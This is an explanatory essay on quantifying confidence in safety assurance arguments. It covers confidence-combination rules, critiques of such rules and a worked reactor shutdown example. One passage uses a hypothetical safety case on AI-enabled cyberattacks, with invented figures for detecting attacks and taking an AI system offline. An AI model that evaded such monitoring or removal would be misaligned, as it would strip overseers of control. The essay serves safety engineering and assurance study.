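In the model, a correct system has a 98.53% chance of passing the tests, and an incorrect one has a 33.07% chance. If the system passes, the probability that it is correct rises from about 98.5% to 99.49%.

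Out of 10,000 systems that match these figures, about 9,851 would be correct, and 9,706 of those would pass. The other 149 would be incorrect, and 49 of those would also pass. Almost every system that passes is therefore correct, mainly because so few were incorrect to begin with.

The tests are weaker evidence than an assessor who saw only the 99.49% might think. Keynes's measure for them is just 0.004. Good's is 0.47, which means that passing the tests multiplies the odds that a system is correct by about three. An assessor who started out neutral would be only about 75% confident after a pass. Failing the tests is not very informative either. A system that fails is still more likely to be correct than not, because 145 correct systems fail, compared with 100 incorrect ones.

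High confidence after a weak test can be reasonable if the earlier confidence was well supported, for example by reviews of the specification. But a manager who attributes that confidence to the test might cancel the reviews to save money, even though most of the confidence came from them.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace part of the weakness to the oracle, which is low-quality in the model and goes unchecked. An oracle is hard to assess directly, so they also require assessors to have high confidence in the specification's testability before testing begins. Testability means how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it is correct.

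| Probability that … | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| a correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| a system that passes is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| a system that fails is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Final confidence rises by only 0.36 percentage points, but the remaining doubt falls from 0.51% to 0.15%, and passing the tests now multiplies the odds by about 7.5 instead of three. Part of the improvement comes from the requirement itself, since in this model a testable specification is also more likely to be correct. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may lie behind DO-178C's objective that developers make sure each low-level requirement can be verified.

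### Can people estimate these probabilities?

Psychologists have found that people often judge probabilities badly. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a standard example in which 1% of a population has a disease. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 9% probability of being ill. When researchers asked people for this probability, the average answer was 85%.

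In another experiment, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people in these experiments may be judging the weight of evidence, even when asked about probability. A positive test makes the disease about nine times as probable, and the description of Linda supports the feminist half of the claim. On this view, measures of weight suit human judgement better than plain probabilities.

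This explanation may be right, but it doesn't help assessors much. Both measures need probabilities as inputs, and a person who answers 85% when the truth is 9% will supply bad ones. Whoever decides whether to deploy a system also needs to know how likely it is to be safe, not only how much the latest evidence helped. And Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case should not accept the claim about Linda, because nothing in the description supports "bank teller", so a reviewer has to resist the intuition they defend.

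Their better reply is that the questions matter more than the numbers. They prefer assessors to estimate the measures, but require them only to consider, in the written justification, how far the evidence supports the claim or distinguishes it from alternatives. In the testing model, Bloomfield and Rushby likewise care less about the values than about "the relationships among them".

The armour example supports this reply. An analyst using Good's measure would ask how probable the bullet-hole figures would be if the fuselage were the wrong place for armour. If engine hits brought planes down, few returning planes would have holes in their engines, which is what the figures show. The analyst can find the problem without estimating anything, but only if they think of that alternative.

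Asking for the same judgement in two ways can also expose confusion. By Bayes' theorem, P(C|E)/P(C) equals P(E|C)/P(E). Suppose an expert says that evidence E raises the probability of claim C from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. If the expert also says that the probability of the evidence is 0.9 overall and 0.95 if the claim is true, the second ratio is only about 1.06, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check can't detect estimates that are wrong but consistent with each other.

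The numbers matter more when a team has to decide what to spend. A better oracle should catch more faulty systems, but whether it is worth paying for depends on whether it cuts the proportion missed from 33% to 13% or only to 31%. A team cannot work that out from invented inputs.

They also matter in deciding whether evidence is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby count an argument as sound only if the weight of its evidence crosses some threshold, but they advise against using a numerical score as a rigid criterion. Two careful reviewers could therefore ask the right questions about the same test campaign and still disagree about whether to accept it.

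## Calculation, and the arithmetic of confidence

Many claims that evidence supports contain numbers, such as how long a memory takes to respond or how often a pump fails. Calculation combines such claims by computing a quantity in the parent claim from quantities in the subclaims, or by proving that the parent claim follows from them.

Suppose the parent claim states how long a program waits for data on average. The program first looks in a cache, a small, fast store that keeps copies of recently used data, and goes to the main store only if the data isn't there. There are three subclaims:

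- A read from the cache takes 1 ms.
- A read from the main store takes 50 ms.
- The cache has the data for 90% of reads.

The average is therefore

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 ms

Anyone can check the arithmetic, so most of the doubt is about the side-claim, which should state that the formula applies to this system and that its assumptions hold. If the 50 ms covers only the main store, a read that misses the cache takes 51 ms, because the program has already spent 1 ms checking the cache, and the average is 6.0 ms. A wrong assumption could matter more. If the team measured the 90% at a quiet time and the figure drops to 80% when the system is busy, the average rises to 10.8 ms under the original formula. A cache that took twice as long to respond would raise it only to 6.8 ms.

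No cache has the right data for exactly 90% of reads, so a careful author would write the subclaims as limits of at most 1 ms, at most 50 ms and at least 90%, which make the average at most 5.9 ms. Whether each value needs an upper or a lower limit depends on how it affects the result. An upper limit on failures per hour, for instance, requires an upper limit on the failures and a lower limit on the hours. The parent claim also has to be about the average, since up to one read in ten can still take 50 ms.

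When the calculation is a proof, the side-claim has to connect the mathematics to the real system. It is easy to prove that the sum of two positive whole numbers is always positive. But on a computer that stores each number in 32 bits, adding 2,000,000,000 to itself typically gives −294,967,296, because the true sum is too large to store. The proof is correct, but it applies to numbers with no upper limit. A suitable side-claim would be that no sum in the program exceeds 2,147,483,647, which engineers can check from the range of the inputs. The author could also prove the property for a model of the program and use a separate substitution to extend it to the program itself.

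### Probabilities in claims and confidence in claims

The 90% in the cache example is part of a claim about the system, and that claim is either true or false. An engineer with only a week of records might be 95% confident that it is true. More records could raise that confidence without any change to the cache. Bloomfield and Rushby call probabilities like the 90% internal to the argument and those like the 95% external.

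Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine tomorrow, and past forecasts of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can add that confidence in the forecast is 95%. This confidence is separate from any probability within the forecast itself, such as a 70% chance of rain.

Authors can often gain confidence by claiming less. The engineer might be 70% confident that the cache serves at least 90% of reads, but 99% confident that it serves at least 80%. Using the second figure raises the upper limit on the average read time from 5.9 ms to 10.8 ms, but the engineer can be much surer of that limit.

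Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for using both kinds of probability together. Let P be the assessor's confidence that the argument is correct. The overall risk is

P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a protection system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 if its safety argument is correct and on 1 in 100 if it is not, and the assessor is 95% confident in the argument. The overall probability of failure is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, which is six times the claimed 0.0001. Most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the claimed failure rate would reduce the total only to 0.00055, whereas raising confidence in the argument to 99% would reduce it to 0.0002.

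People disagree about whether to put numbers on confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a disaster in support of each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are most useful when developers have to decide how much assurance a less critical system needs.

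### The rules of 2022

Assessors estimate confidence in the claims at the bottom of a case, then need a rule for calculating confidence in the claims above. Bloomfield and Rushby offered two such rules in their 2022 report, both of which assume that the parent claim requires every one of its subclaims.

- Product of confidences: multiply the confidences in the subclaims. This is accurate if the subclaims are independent.
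- Sum of doubts: add up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence, and subtract the total from one. If the total exceeds one, the result is zero. This gives a lower limit on confidence however the subclaims are related.

This is reasonable for a calculation. If the engineer is 99% confident in each of the two read times and 95% confident in the cache's 90% hit rate, the doubts add up to 7%. Ignoring any doubt about the side-claim, the engineer can be at least 93% confident that the average read time is no more than 5.9 ms. Multiplying the three confidences gives almost the same figure, 93.1%.

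Small doubts accumulate in a large argument. With 50 claims at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives about 60% overall, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 50%. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case that needed only seven estimates. Each estimate had to be about 99.3% for overall confidence to reach 95% by either method.

The two rules also take little account of how the argument works. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident, from testing, that a program contains no unreachable code. Static analysis then supports the same conclusion with 90% confidence. If the author adds this result as a second subclaim, the product of confidences gives 85.5% and the sum of doubts gives 85%, so the additional supporting evidence lowers the calculated confidence. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they no longer recommended either rule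 for general use, although both remain suitable for some steps and can help reviewers find weak points.

### The replacements of 2025

The new method separates logic from probability. Logically, all the subclaims must still be true. To estimate confidence, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible situation. A concern is a situation in which the parent claim is false, and each subclaim eliminates some concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby give four rules for decompositions, which differ in how the concerns eliminated by the subclaims overlap.

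In diverse support, the subclaims eliminate concerns about the same parent claim in different ways, as testing and static analysis do for unreachable code. Testing leaves a doubt of 5%. If static analysis works independently, it leaves 10% of that 5%, which is 0.5%, so confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%. This rule of multiplying the doubts depends heavily on independence, especially when the individual confidences are low. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% by this rule, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones.

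In a partition, each subclaim deals with its own share of the concerns, and the assessor takes a weighted average. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of two hazards. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from the first hazard alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from all other cases, including both together. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

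The assessor then multiplies this by confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete. At 99%, the result is 89.6%.

In containment, one subclaim eliminates every concern that the others eliminate. The others add nothing, so confidence in the parent claim equals the highest confidence among the subclaims. Nobody would design an argument this way, but taking the highest confidence gives a cautious figure when diverse subclaims support a claim and the author cannot show that they are independent.

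The last rule applies to a cumulative chain, in which each subclaim builds on the ones before it. The assessor multiplies confidence in the first subclaim by confidence in the second given that the first is true, then by confidence in the third given that the first two are true, and so on.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the chain, they assume a confidence of 0.89 in the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 in the third given the first two.

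| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partition, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Partition, unequal weights | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Containment | highest of the three | 0.9 |
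| Diverse support | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

(For unequal weights, Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865, but their terms add up to 0.86.)

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, so the choice of rule can matter far more than a small error in any of the three confidences. A developer who wants a high figure also has a reason to describe the subclaims as diverse. Reviewers should therefore ask developers to justify the rule as well as the inputs.

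Partition is the easiest rule to misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of several cases occurs. In the example with two hazards, 90.5% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system will cope with the next dangerous event, if 60% of such events involve only the first hazard, and so on. But "the system is safe" may mean that it can cope with all three cases. That claim is true only if all three subclaims are true, so confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, the lowest confidence in any subclaim.

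One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples has this problem. In a sketch of an argument that some software is correct, they average 99% confidence in the specification, 97% in the tests and 92% in the test oracle to get 96%. But a wrong oracle undermines the tests, so these are not separate shares of the risk. Confidence that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed 92%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that averaging ignores how these subclaims depend on each other, and recommend a Bayesian belief network for such steps.

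### The incident-response example

The seven-day limit from Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical case on AI-enabled cyberattacks shows how much the wording of subclaims can matter. The parent claim rests on three subclaims, whose time limits add up to seven days:

- Detection: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Revision: the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
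- Removal: the developer takes the AI system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Confidence in the three is 48%, 81% and 56%. Barrett and colleagues assumed the inputs to these figures for illustration, so the figures don't describe any real developer.

The doubts about the three subclaims are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. This is the worst case, in which at least one subclaim is always false. If the assessor knows nothing about how the subclaims are related, the confidence could be anywhere from 0 to 48%, so the result does not show that the plan will fail.

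Bloomfield and Rushby treat the subclaims as a cumulative chain. The revision subclaim is about what happens after the developer has detected an attack, and removal follows revision. The 81% and 56% are therefore already conditional on the earlier steps, and the assessor can simply multiply:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22

Multiplying the confidences also gives 22%, but it treats the subclaims as independent. The chain gives an exact result without that assumption, provided that whoever estimated the 81% and 56% took the earlier steps as given. Someone who instead estimated how often the developer completes the whole process up to revision would have counted failures of detection twice.

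Even with invented inputs, the calculation shows where improvement would help most. Raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would increase the total to 41%. Reaching 90% for removal instead would increase it to 35%, and for revision only to 24%.

### When more evidence lowers the figure

After any of these rules, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim. For unreachable code, the side-claim is that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, the 99.5% falls to

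0.995 × 0.9 ≈ 89.5%

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But testing alone gave 95% confidence, so by this calculation, adding the static analysis lowered the assessor's confidence even though the analysis found nothing wrong. A manager who used these figures to decide what to pay for would therefore cancel the static analysis.

The fault is in how the rule treats the other 10%. Multiplying by 0.9 gives the right answer only if confidence in the parent claim drops to zero whenever the side-claim is false:

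0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 89.5%

That would make sense if a false side-claim destroyed all the support. Here, a false side-claim means that the two methods overlap more than the author thought. The tests would still have taken place, and they would still support the parent claim. If their 95% survives, the result is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 99%

This second calculation is not in Bloomfield and Rushby's report, but it has the same form as their formula for overall risk. The 95% is what their containment rule would give if static analysis added nothing. The remaining doubt is about 1%, compared with more than 10% under the containment rule. The combination would be worse than testing alone only if a false side-claim reduced confidence in the parent claim to below about 55%.

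Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim gives a valid lower limit. The limit is close to the truth when a false side-claim would leave the argument with almost no support, as might happen if the team measured test coverage on the wrong version of the program. But an assessor who compares two arguments needs estimates that are wrong by similar amounts, and this rule underestimates confidence more for an argument that would keep much of its support if the side-claim were false.

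A rival method, set out by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. With their usual settings, 18 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.9, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.1. When a goal depends on an assumption, the assessor must give one opinion of the goal if the assumption is true and another if it is false. The method then weights the two by the opinion of the assumption itself. It therefore does not automatically set confidence in the goal to zero if the assumption is false, but the assessor has to make an extra judgement for every such assumption.

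### Counterexamples from NASA

Before the 2025 revision, there was already doubt about whether any such method gives trustworthy results. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian belief networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway changed a few inputs in the inventors' own examples and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine of the 12 techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the purpose.

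One problem was that good evidence about some hazards could hide bad evidence about another. In an argument about 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless. The technique's score for how well the evidence supported safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, and the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. How finely an analyst divides the hazards is partly a matter of taste, so it should not determine whether a system passes.

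Another technique gave too little weight to whether the list of hazards was complete. With 85% confidence in completeness, it produced 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Reducing the 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only to 86.4%. A third technique used a questionnaire about who had compiled and checked the hazard log. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could receive a very high score because they worked independently and had records of attending training.

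Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 applies these calculations only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. A reviewer would reject a subclaim with almost worthless evidence before anyone averaged it with the others. This deals with the extreme cases but is less effective against a subclaim that only just passes. With 19 equally weighted subclaims at 99% and one at 80%, the average is 98%, and an executive who sees only that figure will not learn about the weak one. Someone who checks the confidence in each subclaim will notice it, and Bloomfield and Rushby intend such checks as one use of the calculations.

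Bloomfield and Rushby's reply on dividing hazards is weaker. Graydon and Holloway's objection also applies to a simple average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a partition should follow the natural divisions of the argument and smaller parts would have different confidences. Their own weighted rule gives a better answer. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten replacements cover a twentieth each, and the average remains 72.5%. However, the shares of risk are then difficult to estimate. Graydon and Holloway found that wherever the papers gave weights for an argument over hazards, the weights were equal.

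The 2025 method does respond strongly to doubts about completeness, because it multiplies by confidence in the side-claim. If the subclaims give 90%, confidence in safety is 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such values appropriate, though they misquote the 0.1% as 0.01% and so arrive at 0.009%. But the same missing figure is a problem here too, since a plant is not almost certainly unsafe just because nobody trusts its list of hazards. The 0.09% is a reasonable measure of how much support the argument provides, but it is far too low as the probability that the plant is safe, which is how Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence.

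Graydon and Holloway's broader objection, which does not depend on counterexamples, is that whoever proposes a technique has to show that it works. They found little evidence that any of the 12 works. The best evidence came from an experiment by Cyra and Górski, in which 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The technique's results differed from the students' answers by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set the technique's parameters, and students may judge arguments differently from experienced assessors. Graydon and Holloway also point out that nobody has reliable data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim.

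Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with derivations and worked examples, not trials, so this objection still stands. They claim less for their rules than some earlier inventors did for theirs. In a revised version from March 2026, they still recommend the method only as "an additional tool" and say reviewers should rely mainly on logic and the search for defeaters.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests that would give better evidence. Different people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also produce similar results. Systems with high scores should have fewer accidents than systems with low scores. Researchers could run the first two tests with a few teams and a single system. The third would take much longer because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

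## A worked example: from "the system is safe" to test results

This example uses an invented nuclear reactor whose shutdown system has two channels, A and B. Each channel has its own sensors and computer, and separate teams wrote the two programs from the same requirements. Either channel can stop the reactor by dropping the control rods into the core, so the system fails only if both channels fail. A demand is any event that requires a shutdown, such as a break in a coolant pipe. The top claim is "the shutdown system is safe".

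### What "safe" means here

Concretion first replaces the top claim, "the system is safe", with a more precise one: "In this plant and its approved operating modes, the system fails to act on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and its action creates no new hazard." The side-claim is that these two conditions cover everything that people who rely on the case mean by "safe".

A reviewer might object that the approved modes leave out refuelling, or that the limit is too high. With one demand a year, the limit allows an average of one failure in 10,000 years at this plant. If 400 plants had the same system, the limit would allow an average of one failure among them every 25 years. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the other defences that could prevent an accident after a failed shutdown.

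The next step is a decomposition by property. One subclaim is that the system fails to act on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the other is that its action creates no new hazard. The parent claim joins these with "and", so the list is complete. The side-claim is that both subclaims are about the same release with the same settings. Engineers could make the system less likely to miss a demand by lowering the temperature at which it acts, but it would then cause more needless reactor shutdowns. If the subclaims were tested at different settings, both could be true even if no single version of the system satisfied both.

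The rest of the example follows the claim about failing to act.

### Two channels that can fail together

A calculation supports this claim with three subclaims:

- Channel A fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000.
- Channel B fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000.
- At most 5% of channel failures strike both channels at once.

A failure that strikes both channels for the same reason is a common-cause failure, and engineers call the shared fraction the beta-factor. If *q* is the probability that a channel fails on a demand and β is the shared fraction, the probability that the system fails is

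βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here βq covers shared failures, and the squared part covers separate failures that happen on the same demand. With the figures above, the result is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The system therefore fails on about 5.1 demands in 100,000, roughly half the limit. The side-claim is that failures without a shared cause are independent, and that nothing outside the two channels can prevent the shutdown. Jammed control rods, for example, would prevent it even if both channels worked, so the author must either exclude the rods from "the system" or add them to the calculation.

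Assuming that all failures are independent would give 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, which is about 50 times too optimistic. *Safety case framework to provide justifiable reliability numbers for software systems* (Holmberg, Bishop and colleagues, 2012) explains that analysts would ideally multiply the figures for two channels, but must allow for factors that affect both, such as a mistake in shared requirements. The two teams in this example worked from the same requirements, so they could have made the same mistake. The paper also reports that developers rarely claim failure probabilities below 1 in 10,000, even for highly diverse software, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a figure of 1 in a million.

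Shared, or common-cause, failures account for 98% of the calculated 5.1 in 100,000. In real systems, too, they are likely to dominate claims about how software affects the reliability of protection functions, according to Valkonen, Guerra and colleagues (2014) in *HARMONICS*. Tyrväinen and Björkman included only common-cause failures and high-level failure events in a simplified risk model of a boiling water reactor.

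The system stays within its limit only while the shared fraction is below about 9.9%. If both channels ran the same program, a software fault would usually affect both, and the system could fail almost as often as a single channel. The safety case therefore needs good evidence that the two programs differ in ways that make shared failures less likely.

### From the plant to a test rig

The team can't break pipes in a working reactor thousands of times, so it tests each channel on a rig that simulates the plant. It then uses substitution to go from "channel A fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 on the rig" to the same claim about the plant. The side-claim is that the rig matches the plant in every respect that affects how often the channel fails.

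One such respect is the mix of demands. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes tests of a real reactor's protection system in which engineers generated each demand in two stages. They first chose a type of event at random, such as a pipe break that causes a loss of coolant, and then details such as the size and location of the break. The probabilities at both stages have to match those in the plant.

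A channel may also run for months between demands in the plant but restart before every test on the rig. A counter that overflows after 100 days of continuous running would then never cause a failure on the rig. The rig's hardware may also be newer than the plant's, so the author needs separate evidence about wear and maintenance.

### How many tests are enough

A second substitution leads from "channel A acted correctly on *n* randomly chosen demands on the rig" to the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 there. If the channel fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* tests with probability

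(1 − p)ⁿ

The team wants a channel at the limit, with *p* = 0.001, to have no more than a 1% chance of passing. It therefore needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms and dividing by log 0.999, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log 0.01 ÷ log 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

The team therefore needs 4,603 tests without a failure. A worse channel would have an even smaller chance of passing them all. The side-claim is that the team chose the demands independently from a fixed mix, that no test affected the next, and that the team did not keep restarting the count until the channel passed.

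This step is inductive, because a bad channel can still pass by luck. The author could make it deductive by weakening the parent claim to "either the channel meets the limit, or it passed a test that it had at most a 1% chance of passing". But the calculation needs the stronger claim that the channel meets the limit, so the author should mark the step as inductive and record the doubt.

The reactor that Littlewood and Wright describe had the same target of 1 failure in 1,000. The regulator's licensing process relied on qualitative arguments, but the utility also volunteered a statistical demonstration. The plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple secondary system without software.

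According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level. Very low failure probabilities are much harder to demonstrate, because a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests.

That is why the author did not test both channels together against the limit of 1 in 10,000. Doing so would take 46,050 demands, or about 320 days at ten minutes per test, compared with 32 days for each channel separately. But the quicker method depends on the 5% figure, which successful tests cannot support because they produce no failures to classify. To show by counting alone, with 99% confidence, that at most 5% of failures are shared, the team would need at least 90 channel failures, none of them shared. At 1 failure in 1,000 demands, collecting them would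 take about 90,000 demands. In practice, as Holmberg and colleagues explain, analysts have to estimate the shared fraction by assessing how diverse the software is, using empirical studies and subjective judgement.

### What the 99% means

The 99% means that a channel that exceeds the limit has less than a 1% chance of passing all the tests. It is not the probability that channel A meets its limit, which also depends on how good the channel was likely to be before the tests.

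Suppose a company develops 1,000 channels, of which 900 fail on just over 1 demand in 1,000 and 100 never fail. About nine of the bad channels and all 100 good ones pass the tests, so a channel that passes has about a 92% probability of meeting the limit. If 900 of the channels were good and 100 bad, the probability would be about 99.9%.

Littlewood and Wright also give a Bayesian calculation, in which the 99% is the probability that the claim is true. If an assessor initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. The two methods differ by only one test, so it is easy to confuse what their results mean. But this assessor starts out thinking there is an even chance that the channel fails on more than half of all demands, and few engineers would believe that of a finished shutdown system.

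Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the limit as the channel's actual failure probability, even with 99% confidence, because the remaining 1% could include far worse values. They prefer to predict future performance directly. After 4,602 successful tests, the same assessor can be 99% confident that the channel will act on all of the next 46 demands, but only 82% confident that it will act on all of the next 1,000.

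### From the test log to the claim

At the bottom of the case, evidence incorporation attaches the test log to the measured claim "channel A acted correctly on 4,603 randomly chosen demands on the rig". The side-claim is that the log is complete, the team tested the release it will install, and the test oracle detected every failure.

A log of 4,603 successes may leave out an earlier campaign that ended in failure. A channel that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each campaign, so if the team starts again after every failure, the channel will eventually pass. Littlewood and Wright therefore ask for more tests after an early failure, because such a failure suggests that the software may be of poor quality. Under one of their rules, if channel A fails on its 1,000th test, the team has to fix the fault and then complete 5,635 further tests without a failure. Their preferred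 rule, which uses predictions of future performance, always makes the next campaign longer, however late the failure came. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the channel worse.

Evidence about the oracle can also be out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an oracle validated extensively against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, those results don't show whether the oracle is correct for the new requirements.

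### How much error can the case tolerate?

Suppose the oracle misses 10% of failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, deal with this by replacing *p* in the formula with *Op*, where *O* is the share of failures that the oracle detects. The 4,603 tests then limit 0.9*p* to 0.001, so the limit on *p* rises to

0.001 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.00111

Each channel may therefore fail on about 1.11 demands in 1,000. The calculated figure for the system rises from 5.1 to 5.7 in 100,000, which is still within the limit of 10. The team could also restore the original channel limit by running 5,115 tests instead of 4,603.

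If the shared fraction is 5%, the system stays within its limit until each channel fails on about 1.93 demands in 1,000, so the oracle could miss up to 48% of failures. But errors can add up. The system would stay within the limit with a 9% shared fraction and a perfect oracle, or with a 5% shared fraction and an oracle that misses 10% of failures. A 9% shared fraction combined with an oracle that misses 10% of failures gives a system figure of about 10.1 in 100,000, just over the limit.

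These figures assume that the oracle is equally likely to miss every kind of failure. If the requirements give the wrong shutdown temperature, and both programs and the oracle follow them, the oracle will miss every resulting failure, even in a million tests. The author needs separate evidence that the requirements are right.

An error in the mix of demands can also invalidate the case. Suppose large pipe breaks make up 10% of the tests but 30% of demands in the plant, and channel A fails only on large breaks. If it fails on 1 demand in 1,000 on the rig, it would fail on 3 in 1,000 in the plant. If the same is true of channel B, the system figure rises to about 15.8 in 100,000.

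Doubt about the shared fraction may be more serious still. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in the 5%, and assumes that the two channels otherwise always fail together. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the overall probability that the system fails is

0.9 × 0.000051 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000146

This exceeds the limit of 0.0001. Under these assumptions, the assessor would need to be about 95% confident in the 5% figure for the overall probability to stay within the limit.

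### A real parallel

The HARMONICS project, which studied nuclear software from 2011 to 2014, published a similar case for a system it called the Stepwise Shutdown System. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the researchers generalised the example from a real confidential case. They justified the software using CAE and estimated its probability of failure on demand using statistical testing.

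The HARMONICS diagram that Rushby reproduces breaks down doubts about the tests much as the invented case does. It includes claims that the test cases are realistic and statistically representative, that the system under test is equivalent to the real one, and that the frequency of demands does not affect the result. The oracle must also fail only in ways that reveal the failure, a stricter condition than catching 90% of failures.

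Most of these conditions are side-claims in the invented case, but the HARMONICS researchers made them subclaims and added up the doubts about them. Their side-claim was that they had identified the sources of doubt and that adding up the doubts was conservative. This approach makes it easier to see how several small doubts combine, but the total is too low if the list of doubts omits a serious problem. The researchers presented the diagram as a sketch that would need further argument and evidence. CORDIS likewise describes the project's combined approach as research that still needs experimentation and validation. The study therefore shows how to set out such a case but is weak evidence that the method gives accurate figures.

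### The side-claims and their evidence

The table lists the side-claims for channel A. Channel B needs its own versions of the last three.

| Step | Side-claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: from "safe" to two conditions | The conditions cover everything that people who rely on the case mean by "safe" | Consultation with the regulator, operators and neighbours; records of past accidents |
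| Decomposition: acting on demand and creating no new hazard | Both subclaims are about the same release with the same settings | Configuration records for every test and analysis |
| Calculation: from the channels to the system | Failures without a shared cause are independent, and nothing outside the channels can prevent a shutdown | An analysis of shared parts, power supplies and requirements; tests of each channel with the other switched off |
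| Substitution: from the rig to the plant | The rig matches the plant in every respect that affects how often the channel fails | Plant records of past demands; comparisons of simulated and real signals; long runs without a restart; maintenance records |
| Substitution: from test results to a failure limit | The team chose demands independently from a fixed mix, no test affected the next, and the team did not restart the count until the channel passed | The program that selected the demands; checks that each test began from a clean state; a test plan that predates the first test |
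| Evidence incorporation: from the log to the measured claim | The log is complete, the team tested the release it will install, and the oracle recognised every failure | Records of all earlier campaigns; checksums of the tested and installed software; trials of the oracle on deliberately wrong responses |

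## What the five types leave out, and where they overlap

The steps in the shutdown example fit the five types easily, but almost any step would. For example, an author might argue that workers will escape a gas leak because the alarm works and they have practised leaving. The author can call this a decomposition of the escape into raising the alarm and getting out, with the side-claim that nothing else matters. A step with one premise is just as easy to label. If the author argues that a pipe will last ten years because a corrosion specialist expects it to, this can be called a substitution from the specialist's opinion to the pipe, with the side-claim that the specialist is right.

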